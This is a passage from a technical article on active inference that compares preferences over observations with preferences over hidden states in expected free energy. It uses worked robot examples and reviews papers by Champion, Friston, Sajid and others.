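Their experiments show how much this can matter. They compared reinforcement learning agents, which received a reward, with an agent that predicts images and matches them to a goal image. In the first task, each agent had to cross a small grid to a green square. The image-matching agent's goal image showed it standing on that square. The reinforcement learning agents soon learned to do the task well. The image-matching agent did not learn to reach the goal quickly and reliably, and its average reward mostly stayed below 0.4 out of a possible 1.

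The second task was to move the tip of a simulated two-part arm into a sphere. The image-matching agent failed in every run. The background never changed and the arm covered few pixels, so almost any position looked nearly right, and the agent could barely tell whether it was getting closer. On a scale where the goal position scored 1.00, a very different position scored 0.98.

Mazzaglia and colleagues keep the goal image but use it without comparing pixels. They train a network to recognise which hidden states and images belong together by contrasting true pairs with mismatched ones. The agent then looks for actions leading to states that fit the goal image. It succeeded at the arm task and reached stable high rewards sooner than the reinforcement learning agents. It also succeeded when the background was a moving video, although the goal image still showed the original plain one. Training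 took 0.84 times as long as for the standard reinforcement learning agent, compared with 3.24 times for the image-matching agent.

This agent no longer minimises G_o as defined above, because its score compares predicted states directly with a preferred observation. The results therefore support giving goals as images, but they are evidence against judging success by comparing pixels. A weakness of the method is that if the agent has never seen the desired outcome, it may settle for the most similar state it knows.

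Comparing observations directly can still work when the agent has only a limited set of options. Fujii and Murata (2025), in *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, built a system for a real robot arm that moves coloured balls between a dish, a pot and a pan while a camera records the scene from the opposite side. People first demonstrated the movements by remote control, recording each valid pair of eight basic behaviours five times. The system learned a model of how the scene changes from these recordings. It also learned a fixed set of "abstract actions", each standing for a sequence of movements, such as taking a ball from the dish to the pan.

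To choose an action, the system predicts the result of every abstract action and gives each one the score

G ≈ −information gain + γ × E[(predicted observation − goal observation)²]

The agent then carries out the sequence with the lowest score. The second term comes from a Gaussian C_o, centred on the goal observation with width σ, and has weight γ = 1/(2σ²). Halving the width makes γ four times as large, so the goal counts for more relative to information. Narrowing the Gaussian is the continuous counterpart of replacing a soft goal with a hard one.

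Fujii and Murata report high success rates on a variety of tasks. Squared error is probably good enough here because the robot only has to rank the results of complete movements. Moving a ball to the wrong container changes the picture more than a slight shift of the arm does, and the robot never has to follow tiny improvements in pixel distance. The information gain matters when the pot has its lid on, since the camera cannot show whether a ball is inside. In uncertain situations like this, the robot switched between exploring and pursuing its goal.

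## Preferences over hidden states

If the three-room robot has to deliver a parcel to the study, its owner cares which room the robot is in, and the sensor reading matters only as evidence of that. The designer can express this by defining the goal over hidden states. C_s then gives 0.05 to the kitchen, 0.05 to the hall and 0.90 to the study.

### Scoring a policy by where it leads

With preferences over states, the expected free energy of a policy is

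G_s = KL[Q(s|policy) ‖ C_s] + E_Q(s|policy)[H[P(o|s)]]

The ambiguity is the same as in G_o. Only the risk differs, because it now compares predicted rooms with preferred rooms. For "right, right" after the reading "kitchen", the predicted probabilities are 0.007 for the kitchen, 0.121 for the hall and 0.873 for the study, so

risk = 0.007 ln (0.007/0.05) + 0.121 ln (0.121/0.05) + 0.873 ln (0.873/0.90) = 0.066

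Adding the ambiguity of 0.865 gives a G_s of 0.931. Nearly all of this comes from the study's poor sensor, even though the goal does not include readings.

The ambiguity can change what the robot does. Suppose it could reach either the kitchen or the study with certainty. The study's ambiguity is higher by 0.259, so the robot would choose the study only if C_s made it at least e^0.259, or about 1.3, times as probable as the kitchen. If C_s favored the study by less than that, the robot would still go to the kitchen.

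G_s also has a second form, which Champion and colleagues derive by treating the goal as a joint target over states and observations:

1. Write both terms as averages over the pairs of state and observation that the agent predicts:
G_s = E[ln Q(s|policy) − ln C_s(s)] − E[ln P(o|s)]
2. The average of ln Q(s|policy) is minus the entropy of the predicted states. Separate it from the rest:
G_s = −H[Q(s|policy)] − E[ln C_s(s) + ln P(o|s)]
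3. Let the target use the agent's own likelihood, so that T(o,s) = P(o|s) C_s(s). The sum of the two logarithms is then ln T(o,s):
G_s = −E[ln T(o,s)] − H[Q(s|policy)]

The first term is the expected energy, a name from physics, where improbable configurations have high energy. It is low when the policy leads to preferred states in which the sensors are reliable. The second term subtracts the entropy of the predicted states, so a policy scores better if it could lead to many different states.

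| Policy | Risk over states | Ambiguity | Expected energy | Entropy of predicted states | G_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 1.449 | 0.704 | 2.977 | 0.824 | 2.153 |
| right, stay | 1.208 | 0.723 | 2.780 | 0.848 | 1.931 |
| right, right | 0.066 | 0.865 | 1.339 | 0.408 | 0.931 |

The ranking is the same as under G_o, but "right, right" now leads "right, stay" by 1.00 instead of 0.63, because the sensor's errors no longer affect the risk.

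Champion and colleagues interpret the entropy term as a reason for the agent to keep its options open. But the term counts all uncertainty about where the agent will be, whatever the cause, so it can also favour unreliable movement. Suppose C_s gives the kitchen and the hall 0.5 each, and the robot is in the kitchen with one move left. If its wheels are reliable, going right is certain to take it to the hall, and the risk is 0.693. If the wheels slip half the time, the same move leaves it in either room with equal probability and the risk is zero, so the less reliable robot gets the better score.

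G_s, unlike G_o, can't be split into information gain and pragmatic value. Champion and colleagues recover only the two forms above when they start from G_s.

### The argument for G_s

The best reason for using G_s is that it has a derivation, which Champion and colleagues trace to an appendix of the 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston. The derivation starts from the premise that the agent's distribution over states will equal its preferred distribution at some future time. It follows that the agent minimises risk over states plus ambiguity.

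We can derive the conclusion from the premise using Q(policy), the probability that the agent follows a policy, and Q(s), the distribution over future states averaged over all policies.

1. By the premise, Q(s) = C_s(s) for every state, so E[ln Q(s) − ln C_s(s)] = 0.
2. By Bayes' rule, Q(s) = Q(policy) Q(s|policy) / Q(policy|s).
3. Put this into step 1:
E[ln Q(policy)] + E[KL[Q(s|policy) ‖ C_s]] + E[H[Q(policy|s)]] = 0
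4. Assume that the last term, the uncertainty about the policy once the state is given, equals the average ambiguity. The second and third terms then add up to the average G_s:
E[ln Q(policy) + G_s(policy)] = 0
5. The simplest solution sets the bracket to zero for every policy, so that Q(policy) = exp(−G_s). Policies with a low G_s are therefore the more probable ones.

Step 4 is a strong assumption. It requires someone who knew which room the robot had reached to be exactly as unsure about which policy took it there as about its next sensor reading. If the sensor were perfect, the ambiguity would be zero, so the robot could never use two different policies that might end in the same room.

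The premise is also doubtful for a designed agent. After the robot observes "kitchen", no two-step policy gives it more than a 0.873 chance of being in the study, so no mixture of policies can reach the preferred 0.90. With three moves it could match C_s exactly, but this would require ending up in the wrong room one time in ten. The parcel's owner would prefer that the robot move right three times, which gets it to the study with probability 0.98.

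The premise is more plausible for organisms, which have to stay within a limited range of states to survive. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* similarly concludes, from physical assumptions about how biological agents interact with the world, that these agents minimise risk and ambiguity about external states. An engineer can take this as a reason to try G_s, but a robot does not have to satisfy those assumptions.

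Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only G_s. When the two kinds of preference are compatible, G_s is never lower than G_o, but Champion and colleagues point out that justifying the larger quantity does not justify the smaller one. Repeating the calculation with observations in place of states does not justify G_o either, because step 3 would then contain the uncertainty about the policy given the observation. There is no obvious reason for this to equal the ambiguity, which is the uncertainty about the observation given the state.

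### What the designer has to know first

To write C_s, a designer must know which states the model has and what each one represents. Champion and colleagues note that this requires a full model, and that an agent may have to learn its model's structure before anyone can specify which states are good.

A C_s is also specific to one model, because two agents may organise their internal states differently, as Mazzaglia and colleagues note in their survey. Suppose a second robot's model treats the hall and the study as a single state. An engineer who copied the first robot's C_s into it would have no separate study state to assign the 0.90 to. The two robots could, however, share a C_o if they had the same sensor.

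These difficulties don't arise when people build the model by hand, as with the grid of tiles that Torresan and colleagues use. Human-computer interaction is another convenient case, because the people who build the software know its internal states and could write C_s directly for a simulated user. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* describes a user as an agent who acts to bring the computer's unobservable internal states to preferred values. Someone who clicks "save", for example, wants the file to be on the disk, and the message on the screen is only evidence that it is. In the paper's outline of such an agent, the preferences are over states, and observations serve only to correct the agent's beliefs. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test how well this would work.

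### Planning backwards from an intended state

Knowing the states also lets an agent plan in reverse. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, give an agent an "intended state" where it should finish, and work backwards from there to its present position. Suppose the three-room robot is in the kitchen and its intended state is the study. The method, which they call inductive planning, works like this:

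1. Mark the study.
2. Mark every room from which some action can lead to a marked room. This adds the hall. The calculation needs only a yes or no for each transition, so it ignores exact probabilities and is very fast.
3. Repeat until the robot's present room is marked. The kitchen is marked on the second round, so the study is two moves away.
4. Go back one round. After its next move the robot should be in the hall or the study, because it can still reach the study in one move from either of them.
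5. Add a large penalty to any policy that would probably leave the robot anywhere else, which here means the kitchen.

The agent adds this penalty to its ordinary expected free energy, which in this paper still contains preferences over observations. The method therefore combines preferences over states and observations, and does not minimise G_s. The intended state determines where the agent should finish, while C_o applies along the whole route.

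A simulated maze shows how intended states and preferences over observations work together. The agent could observe only whether it was on a white or a black square. It explored for 256 steps to learn the layout, and then received a target location as its intended state and a preference for observing white. It took a shortcut across one black square when this preference was weak, but a route of about 20 steps that stayed on white when the preference was stronger.

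Friston and colleagues also simulated a version of the video game Pong based on an experiment with living neurons in a dish. Whenever the agent missed the ball, its sensors received random input. An agent with no intended states learned to avoid this input and managed rallies of up to seven hits on a small court. On a wider and shallower court, it had to move the paddle earlier, and its rallies never exceeded four hits. Friston and colleagues then defined the intended states as those in which the paddle hits the ball. On the harder court, the agent now produced rallies of four to six hits after about a minute of simulated time and played fluently after three minutes.

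The largest difference appeared in a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the agent rearranges four balls on three towers to match a target. The agent's model had 360 states, one for each arrangement. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, with up to 12 moves per problem. The agent with preferences over observations solved only those that needed four moves or fewer. The agent with an intended state solved all 100, including some that needed eight moves or more.

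These results are good evidence for planning backwards, but weaker evidence for putting preferences on states. Both puzzle agents looked only one move ahead, but the second also had information about which moves led towards the target. The first had to rely on how similar each arrangement looked to the target, which is a poor guide when a solution requires moving a ball out of place temporarily. The observations showed the position of every ball, so an engineer could have found the intended state from a picture of the target and then planned backwards from it.

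The method also depends heavily on the agent's model. Friston and colleagues say it works only with precise goals and precise knowledge of how states change. They say a baby could not act intentionally in their sense because it lacks a precise model of hidden states. In the Pong simulation, the agent had to learn what each state looked like, but the researchers supplied the list of states and the transitions between them, and specified which states counted as hits.

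### States that a neural network has learned

When a neural network learns the hidden states from data, nobody supplies a list of them. These states, often called latent states, are typically long strings of numbers or category labels, so an engineer needs an indirect way to set C_s.

An engineer can set preferences over states by showing the agent a preferred observation and letting its model infer the state. Mazzaglia and colleagues report that researchers have done this with simulated and real robots. The inferred goal depends on what the agent believed beforehand. If the three-room robot considers every room equally likely, the reading "study" gives a C_s of 0.125 for the kitchen, 0.125 for the hall and 0.75 for the study. If it has just received the reading "kitchen" and has not moved, the same goal reading gives about 0.30, 0.04 and 0.67. Unless the engineer fixes the prior belief used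 for this inference, the agent's goal will vary with its current beliefs.

An agent can also learn its preferences from experts. Mazzaglia and colleagues' survey mentions work that learns preferences over states this way, but *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) avoids latent states altogether. Its agent learns P(next observation | current observation) from demonstrations and uses it as the preferred distribution, so the preference changes as the task proceeds. This helps in MountainCar, a standard test in which an underpowered car must first drive away from its goal to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. A fixed preference for the goal position discourages that first move.

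Shin and colleagues trained the preferences on 5,000 pairs of successive observations and averaged their results over 50 runs. The agent with learned preferences solved MountainCar, while one with a fixed preference learned very little. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the agent with a fixed preference succeeded but learned more slowly. Directly copying the expert's actions did about as well as the new method on MountainCar and better on CartPole, so on these simple tasks the new method is mainly an improvement over a badly chosen fixed goal. The order of training is still useful, because the preferences are complete before the agent begins to learn its model of the environment and so do not depend on what its latent states turn out to mean.

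### Preferences learned from experience

An agent can also develop preferences without a designer or an expert. *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019) describes an agent that starts with no preference between observations and forms one by counting what it observes. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) extends this to latent states in a method called Pepper.

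Suppose the three-room robot starts with a count of 1 for every room and adds 1 to a room's count for each time step it spends there. After 18 steps in the kitchen and one in the hall, the counts are 19, 2 and 1. Dividing by their total gives a C_s of 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05. The robot now prefers the kitchen because it has spent most of its time there, although nobody chose the kitchen as a goal.

Sajid and colleagues tested Pepper in FrozenLake, a grid of frozen tiles, holes and goals, from which they removed the reward. They first trained a neural network to model the grid, with a latent state of 50 variables that could each take 64 values. They then froze the network, so that only the preferences could change, and ran ten agents for 50 episodes of 50 steps. The agents' score was G_s plus a bonus for learning about the model's parameters. The map either stayed the same or changed every 40,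 20, 10 or 1 steps. Sajid and colleagues measured exploration as the largest distance between any position on one path and the nearest position on another. A low value means the agent kept repeating its route.

On a fixed map, the agents settled in a small patch of the grid and grew steadily more confident in their preferences. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they stopped exploring and went straight to one of two favourite locations, depending on where they started. A comparison group that learned preferences over tile type, which had only four categories, showed no such clear pattern. Sajid and colleagues conclude that an agent needs many categories to develop distinct preferences.

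Part of the contrast between the fixed and changing maps may simply come from where the agents started. They always started from the same place on the fixed map but somewhere new in each episode on the changing maps, which would make their paths differ in any case. Starting positions can't explain why exploration fell again when the map changed at every step, since those agents also had varying starts.

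A second experiment placed three agents in a simulated room with coloured floor tiles and grey walls, which they saw as 32 by 32 pixel images. The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and those that started beside one often stayed there. Grey walls were common and easy to predict, so the agents had quickly accumulated counts for them. This is a version of the dark room problem in which the agents learned their preference for dull surroundings by counting what they saw most often.

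Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that without a reward, a designer has no clear way to specify what the agent should do. They advise against using Pepper where people need to control the agent's behaviour, as in autonomous vehicles.

### When the representation changes

The preferences in these experiments are hard to interpret. In one example on a fixed map, an agent's counts accumulated mostly in state category 25. The number means nothing outside that network, so Sajid and colleagues could interpret the preference only by watching where the agent went.

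They froze the network's weights, so they did not test what would happen if it kept learning, but there is good reason to expect problems. Suppose the three-room robot numbers its states 1, 2 and 3 for the kitchen, hall and study, and retraining happens to swap 1 and 3. The columns of A and the entries of B and D are reordered to match, so the new model predicts exactly the same readings as the old one and has the same variational free energy, and the data do not favour either numbering. But if the stored C_s is still 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, its largest value now applies to the kitchen, and the robot will go there. A C_o of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 would be unaffected, because retraining does not renumber the sensor's readings.

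A real network is more likely to change gradually than to swap two labels, which may make the error harder to notice. Forgetting old preferences would limit how long the error lasts. Sajid and colleagues tested a version of Pepper that discarded its preferences after five episodes, and one agent's preference moved from category 24 to category 11 even on a fixed map. These agents also explored more consistently, because they never became very confident in their preferences. Forgetting therefore suits an agent that is free to develop new preferences, but not one with a fixed task.

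For a fixed task, the engineer can store examples of the desired observations and infer the preferred states from them again whenever the network changes. The agent can still plan with C_s, but the lasting record of its goal is a set of observations.

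## When the two kinds of preference agree and when they conflict

A designer who writes C_s for the three-room robot also settles, perhaps without noticing, how often each reading should appear. If the robot were in the kitchen, hall and study with the preferred probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, its sensor would read "kitchen" with probability

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.315

The same calculation gives 0.135 for "hall" and 0.550 for "study". In matrix notation, C_o = A C_s. Preferences that satisfy this equation are compatible, meaning both come from a single joint target over rooms and readings. The robot's earlier C_o of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 is not compatible with its C_s, even though the two have the same numbers.

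### The difference between the two scores

When C_s and C_o are compatible, an exact formula gives the difference between G_s and G_o. The joint target, T(o,s) = P(o|s) C_s(s), combines the model's own likelihood with C_s. Bayes' rule then gives C(s|o), the probability of each state given an observation if the states followed C_s. The derivation uses the chain rule for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which splits the divergence between two joint distributions into the divergence for one variable plus the average divergence for the other given the first. Every Q below depends on the policy, which the formulas omit.

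1. Split the joint divergence with the states first:
KL[Q(o,s) ‖ T(o,s)] = KL[Q(s) ‖ C_s] + E_Q(s)[KL[Q(o|s) ‖ T(o|s)]]
2. The prediction and the target share the likelihood P(o|s), so the last term is zero:
KL[Q(o,s) ‖ T(o,s)] = KL[Q(s) ‖ C_s]
3. Split the same divergence with the observations first:
KL[Q(o,s) ‖ T(o,s)] = KL[Q(o) ‖ C_o] + E_Q(o)[KL[Q(s|o) ‖ C(s|o)]]
4. The right-hand sides of steps 2 and 3 are equal, so the risk over states is the risk over observations plus an extra term:
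KL[Q(s) ‖ C_s] = KL[Q(o) ‖ C_o] + E_Q(o)[KL[Q(s|o) ‖ C(s|o)]]
5. Add the ambiguity, which is the same in both scores, to each side:
G_s − G_o = E_Q(o)[KL[Q(s|o) ‖ C(s|o)]]

The right-hand side of step 5 is an average of divergences, which are never negative, so G_s is an upper bound on G_o. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) uses the same reasoning to show that a divergence between joint distributions is at least as large as the divergence between their marginals.

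The formula requires compatible preferences. With the robot's original C_o, "right, right" has a G_s of 0.931 and a G_o of 1.308, so G_s is no longer an upper bound on G_o.

### What the gap measures

The gap is the average divergence of one observer's belief about the robot's location from another's, when both see the same reading. The first observer knows the robot's policy and uses it to predict the location, while the second assumes that the location follows C_s. The gap measures how far the robot is from its preferred states in ways that the readings alone do not show.

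Suppose the robot has just read "kitchen", has one move left and goes right. If its next reading is "hall", the observer who knows the policy gives the hall a probability of 0.93. The observer who assumes C_s gives the hall only 0.30 and the study 0.67, because a robot that is nearly always in the study produces most of its "hall" readings there. The divergence between these beliefs is 0.894. For the readings "kitchen" and "study" it is 0.719 and 0.569. The robot expects "kitchen", "hall" and "study" with probabilities 0.212, 0.526 and 0.263, so the gap is

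0.212 × 0.719 + 0.526 × 0.894 + 0.263 × 0.569 = 0.772

Da Costa and colleagues state the relation in step 4 but then treat the gap as approximately zero, which lets them replace the risk over states with the risk over observations. They recommend this replacement when the agent does not yet know its model or is still changing its set of states. Better inference would not remove the gap, although their description of it as a divergence between a predicted and a "true" posterior suggests that it would. In this example, inference is exact and the gap is still larger than the robot's risk over readings (0.437). The gap comes from the difference between where the policy leads and where the designer wants the robot to be, so only a different policy or a different goal can change it.

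### Preferences that no distribution over states can produce

Every C_s has a compatible C_o, which the designer can find by multiplying by A. The reverse is not true. Champion and colleagues show this with two states and a sensor that is right 60% of the time, so that the columns of A are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The designer prefers the first reading with probability 0.8, which makes C_o (0.8, 0.2). This A has an inverse, so there is exactly one solution for C_s:

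C_s = A⁻¹ C_o = (3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2, −2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2) = (2, −1)

The solution, (2, −1), adds up to one, but a probability can't be negative or greater than one. Rescaling doesn't help because the solution is unique. Replacing it with the nearest valid probabilities, (1, 0), gives a C_o of (0.6, 0.4) instead of (0.8, 0.2).

There is no valid answer because the sensor is too unreliable. An agent that is always in the first state gets the first reading only 60% of the time, and an agent that is always in the second state gets it 40% of the time. Any mixture of the two states gives a rate between these. To get the first reading 80% of the time, the agent would have to be in the first state with a probability greater than 1.

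Champion and colleagues also describe the restriction geometrically. All preferences over two readings lie on a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Each column of A is a point on that segment, and multiplying C_s by A gives a weighted average of the columns. The compatible preferences are therefore the points between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which make up one fifth of the segment. A more accurate sensor moves the columns towards the ends, so more preferences are compatible. If each state has its own reading and always produces it, every C_o is compatible.

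The possible preferences over three readings form a triangle, and the columns of the robot's A are the corners of a smaller triangle inside it. The smaller triangle contains every C_o that is compatible with some C_s, and it covers 35% of the area, which equals the determinant of A. The robot's C_o of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 lies outside it. Solving for C_s gives −0.53, −0.07 and 1.60, which aren't valid probabilities, so no possible C_s is compatible with this C_o, including the one the designer wrote. For this sensor, a compatible C_o can't give "study" more than 0.60 or "hall" less than 0.10. A hard goal over readings, which puts nearly all the probability on one of them, is incompatible with every C_s unless the sensor is very accurate.

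Compatibility can also change as an agent learns. Suppose an agent begins with a model in which its two-state sensor is right 90% of the time. A C_o of (0.8, 0.2) is compatible with a C_s of (0.875, 0.125). If the agent later learns that the sensor is right only 60% of the time, the same C_o is no longer compatible with any C_s.

Champion and colleagues leave open whether preferences that an agent learns from experience are compatible with its likelihood. If an agent learns C_o by counting its observations, the learned C_o should end up compatible or very close to it, provided that the model's A is accurate, because over a long period the frequencies of the readings approach A multiplied by the share of time spent in each state. Early counts are less reliable. Suppose the agent starts with a count of one for each reading and spends ten steps in the first state. With a sensor that is right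 60% of the time, there is a 38% chance that it gets the first reading at least seven times, which would make its C_o incompatible.

### Minimising the upper bound

Because G_s is an upper bound on G_o, Champion and colleagues conclude that "minimising the upper bound will also minimise the EFE" (the expected free energy, here G_o). If this were right, an agent with compatible preferences would choose the same policy with either score.

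It is not right in general, as an example with the same two-state sensor shows. Let C_s be (0.9, 0.1), so that the compatible C_o is (0.58, 0.42). Policy 1 leads to the first state with probability 0.75 and otherwise to the second. Policy 2 always leads to the first state. The risks over states are

Policy 1: 0.75 ln (0.75/0.9) + 0.25 ln (0.25/0.1) = 0.0923
Policy 2: 1 × ln (1/0.9) = 0.1054

Policy 1 produces the readings with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and policy 2 with 0.60 and 0.40. The risks over readings are

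Policy 1: 0.55 ln (0.55/0.58) + 0.45 ln (0.45/0.42) = 0.0018
Policy 2: 0.60 ln (0.60/0.58) + 0.40 ln (0.40/0.42) = 0.0008

The two columns of A have the same entropy, so the ambiguity is equal and only the risks can affect the choice:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over states | 0.0923 | 0.1054 | 1 |
| Risk over readings | 0.0018 | 0.0008 | 2 |
| Gap | 0.0905 | 0.1045 | |
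| Ambiguity | 0.6730 | 0.6730 | equal |
| G_s | 0.7653 | 0.7784 | 1 |
| G_o | 0.6748 | 0.6738 | 2 |

An agent that minimises G_s chooses policy 1, and an agent that minimises G_o chooses policy 2. C_s gives the second state a probability of 0.1, and the divergence over states penalises policy 2 for never visiting it more than it penalises policy 1 for visiting it too often. Because the sensor is noisy, the policies differ much less in their readings than in the states they visit. Policy 2's readings are closer to the preferred 0.58, which policy 2 misses by 0.02 and policy 1 by 0.03.

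Minimising an upper bound works in perception, which may be why the claim seems plausible. Variational free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of an observation. That surprise does not depend on the agent's belief, so when the agent lowers the bound by changing its belief, it can only narrow the gap between the two. In planning, changing the policy changes both G_o and the gap between G_o and G_s, so a policy can have the lowest G_s because its gap is small, even though another policy has a lower G_o.

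Champion and colleagues say that an agent whose true objective is G_s can't rely on minimising G_o, because minimising a lower bound does not necessarily minimise the quantity it bounds. The same objection applies to an agent that minimises G_s when its true objective is G_o.

The bound still provides a weaker guarantee. The policy that minimises G_s has a G_o no higher than its G_s. Its G_o also exceeds that of the policy with the lowest G_o by at most the difference between the two policies' gaps. In the example, that limit is 0.0140 and the actual excess is 0.0010. If a policy matches C_s exactly, its gap and both of its risks are zero, so the two scores can disagree only if another policy has lower ambiguity.

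### A larger reversal in the three-room robot

The two policies above differ very little under either score, so an agent that used softmax probabilities would choose policy 1 about half the time in both cases. The two scores can disagree much more, as the three-room robot example shows.

Suppose again that the robot has read "kitchen" and has one move left. Its C_s is 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and this time its C_o is the compatible 0.315, 0.135 and 0.550:

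| Move | Risk over rooms | Risk over readings | Ambiguity | G_s | G_o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.270 | 0.424 | 0.646 | 2.916 | 1.070 |
| Stay | 1.449 | 0.238 | 0.704 | 2.153 | 0.942 |
| Right | 1.208 | 0.437 | 0.723 | 1.931 | 1.160 |

Going right has the best G_s and the worst G_o. Under the softmax rule, the robot would go right with probability 0.46 if it used G_s and 0.30 if it used G_o. The owner would want it to go right, because going right raises the robot's chance of being in the study from 0.25 to 0.325.

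G_o favours staying because the sensor often reads "kitchen" when the robot is in the study. The compatible C_o therefore gives "kitchen" a fairly high probability and "hall" a low one. Going right would probably take the robot to the hall, where most readings are "hall", so its readings would look less like those of a robot in the study than if it had stayed in the kitchen. G_o still favours staying when C_s is made sharper. As the probability C_s gives the study approaches 1, the compatible C_o approaches 0.3 for "kitchen", 0.1 for "hall" and 0.6 for "study", and G_o remains better for staying than for going right.

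The designer's original, incompatible C_o does better here. Going right has a lower G_o than staying (1.942 against 2.124), so the robot goes right, as it does under G_s. Compatibility therefore does not determine whether two agents will make the same choice. It means only that one joint target can contain both preferences.

Neither score is consistently better for someone who just wants the agent to reach a particular state. G_s gives the better choice for the robot, but in the two-state example it favours the policy that reaches the first state only 75% of the time. The robot's problem is easier with two moves left, and "right, right" then has the lowest score of all nine policies under both G_s and the compatible G_o.

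### Which formulas follow from which definition

Champion and colleagues call the task of deriving every common formula for expected free energy from one definition the "unification problem". They consider four formulas and try G_o and G_s in turn as the definition. Their results are:

| | If G_o is the definition | If G_s is the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | recovered | not recovered |
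| Minus information gain minus pragmatic value | recovered | not recovered |
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | recovered | recovered |
| Expected energy minus entropy of states | recovered | recovered |
| Justification in the literature | no | yes |

The first column overstates what is recovered. If G_o is the definition, the two state-based formulas do not equal it in general. Champion and colleagues count them as recovered because they are upper bounds on G_o, but counting them this way depends on the claim that minimising an upper bound is enough.

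If a formula had to equal the definition to count as recovered, each definition would recover two of the four formulas. G_o would lose its advantage in the table, and the only remaining difference between the two definitions would be the justification of G_s, which has a doubtful premise.

### Other ways to build a joint target

The restriction on C_o comes from requiring the joint target to use the model's likelihood. de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, give a general template that makes the alternatives easier to see. Leaving out the terms for learning parameters, it is

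G = E[ln Q(s|policy) − ln T(o,s)]

Different choices of the joint target T produce different scores:

| Joint target T(o,s) | Resulting score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| P(o\|s) C_s(s) | G_s | C_o must equal A C_s |
| C_o(o) C(s\|o), with C(s\|o) chosen freely | G_o plus a gap | T may describe a different sensor |
| C_o(o) Q(s\|o,policy) | G_o | T changes with the policy |

de Vries and colleagues use the first and last of these targets, and describe the resulting scores as "distinct cost functions" that share the same criteria. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, discusses the remaining one, which starts from a preference over observations and adds an arbitrary distribution over states for each observation. An appendix derives the same kind of gap as before, the average of KL[Q(s|o) ‖ C(s|o)], so G_o is a lower bound on the full score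 here too.

This approach allows any C_o, including the (0.8, 0.2) that had no solution earlier. Suppose the designer sets C(s|o) to the belief an agent would form from each reading if it initially considered both states equally likely. These beliefs are (0.6, 0.4) after the first reading and (0.4, 0.6) after the second. The target probability is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 for the first state and 0.44 for the second.

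This target implies a sensor different from the real one. The implied sensor would give the first reading with probability 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, in the first state and 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, in the second. The real sensor gives it with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The agent can't change its sensor in this problem, so no policy can match the joint target.

Wei also asks which C(s|o) would make the gap as small as possible. The answer depends on the actions the agent is evaluating, so the agent would have to keep updating C(s|o) while it plans. For any single policy, the gap disappears if C(s|o) equals the agent's own posterior, Q(s|o,policy), which is the target in the last row of the table. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) also builds its target this way, on the grounds that people often express preferences about outcomes rather than hidden states.

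With this choice, the target no longer contains an independent preference over states. If a policy always leads to one state, its target gives that state a probability of one, whether it is the first state or the second. Only C_o is the same for every policy. This is a reasonable way to justify using G_o when the designer cares only about observations, but it can't represent an owner who cares about a particular state and judges every policy by the same standard.

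A designer could also write the whole joint table directly. Hafner and colleagues allow a target over all variables at once, and its entries do not have to add up to one. For two states and two readings, the table has only four entries, but a large model's table may be difficult to fill in sensibly.

### From the 2024 version to the 2026 version

Champion and colleagues released the first version of *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* in February 2024 and published the final version in *Neural Computation* in February 2026. Both versions contain the bound, the claim about minimising the upper bound, the (2, −1) example and the table of formulas. Champion and colleagues mainly changed how widely they apply the restriction on preferences.

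According to the 2024 abstract, if G_o is the definition, the agent "cannot have arbitrary prior preferences over observations". The paper concludes that modellers must either choose preferences that avoid the conflict or give up the theoretical connection between the four formulas. A reader could easily take this to mean that many existing agents with preferences over observations are faulty.

The 2026 version limits the dilemma to cases "when preferences over both states and observations are required". Its added discussion section says that the problem lies in the mathematical derivations and does not make existing agents incoherent. An agent with either kind of preference can plan well if it uses the matching score. In the two-state sensor example, with a C_o of (0.8, 0.2), the risk over readings is 0.105 for always reaching the first state and 0.382 for always reaching the second. The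 agent can't match C_o exactly, but it can still tell that the first policy comes closer.

According to the new discussion, preferences over states are always valid and are therefore "safer" when a designer needs both kinds, although preferences over observations are often more practical. The discussion leaves open the empirical question of whether agents behave differently when they minimise G_s instead of G_o. The two reversals above show that they can, but not how often this happens in realistic tasks.

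The narrower claim is better supported. It does not affect agents built with *pymdp* that have only a C_o, but it matters for models such as Waldeck's, which can include preferences over both states and observations. The designer of such a model can write C_s and calculate C_o from it, which guarantees a consistent joint target. This is "safer" only in the sense that the mathematics is valid. The robot that stayed in the kitchen had a valid C_o, so the designer should still check which policies the calculated C_o favours.

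## The assumption that states are observed exactly

Many papers don't need to compare C_s with C_o because they assume that the agent observes each state exactly. Each state produces its own observation with certainty, so A is the identity matrix and o = s. For example, a robot's location sensor would read "kitchen" whenever the robot is in the kitchen and at no other time.

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, begin with this case. Their agent faces a Markov decision process, which is a POMDP with fully observed states. It knows its past and present states and predicts only future ones. They first define G as the risk over states, and add the ambiguity term later for partially observable problems. Because the agent knows its present state exactly, researchers can use the simpler setting to study topics such as planning or learning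 without having to model a sensor.

### What exact observation removes

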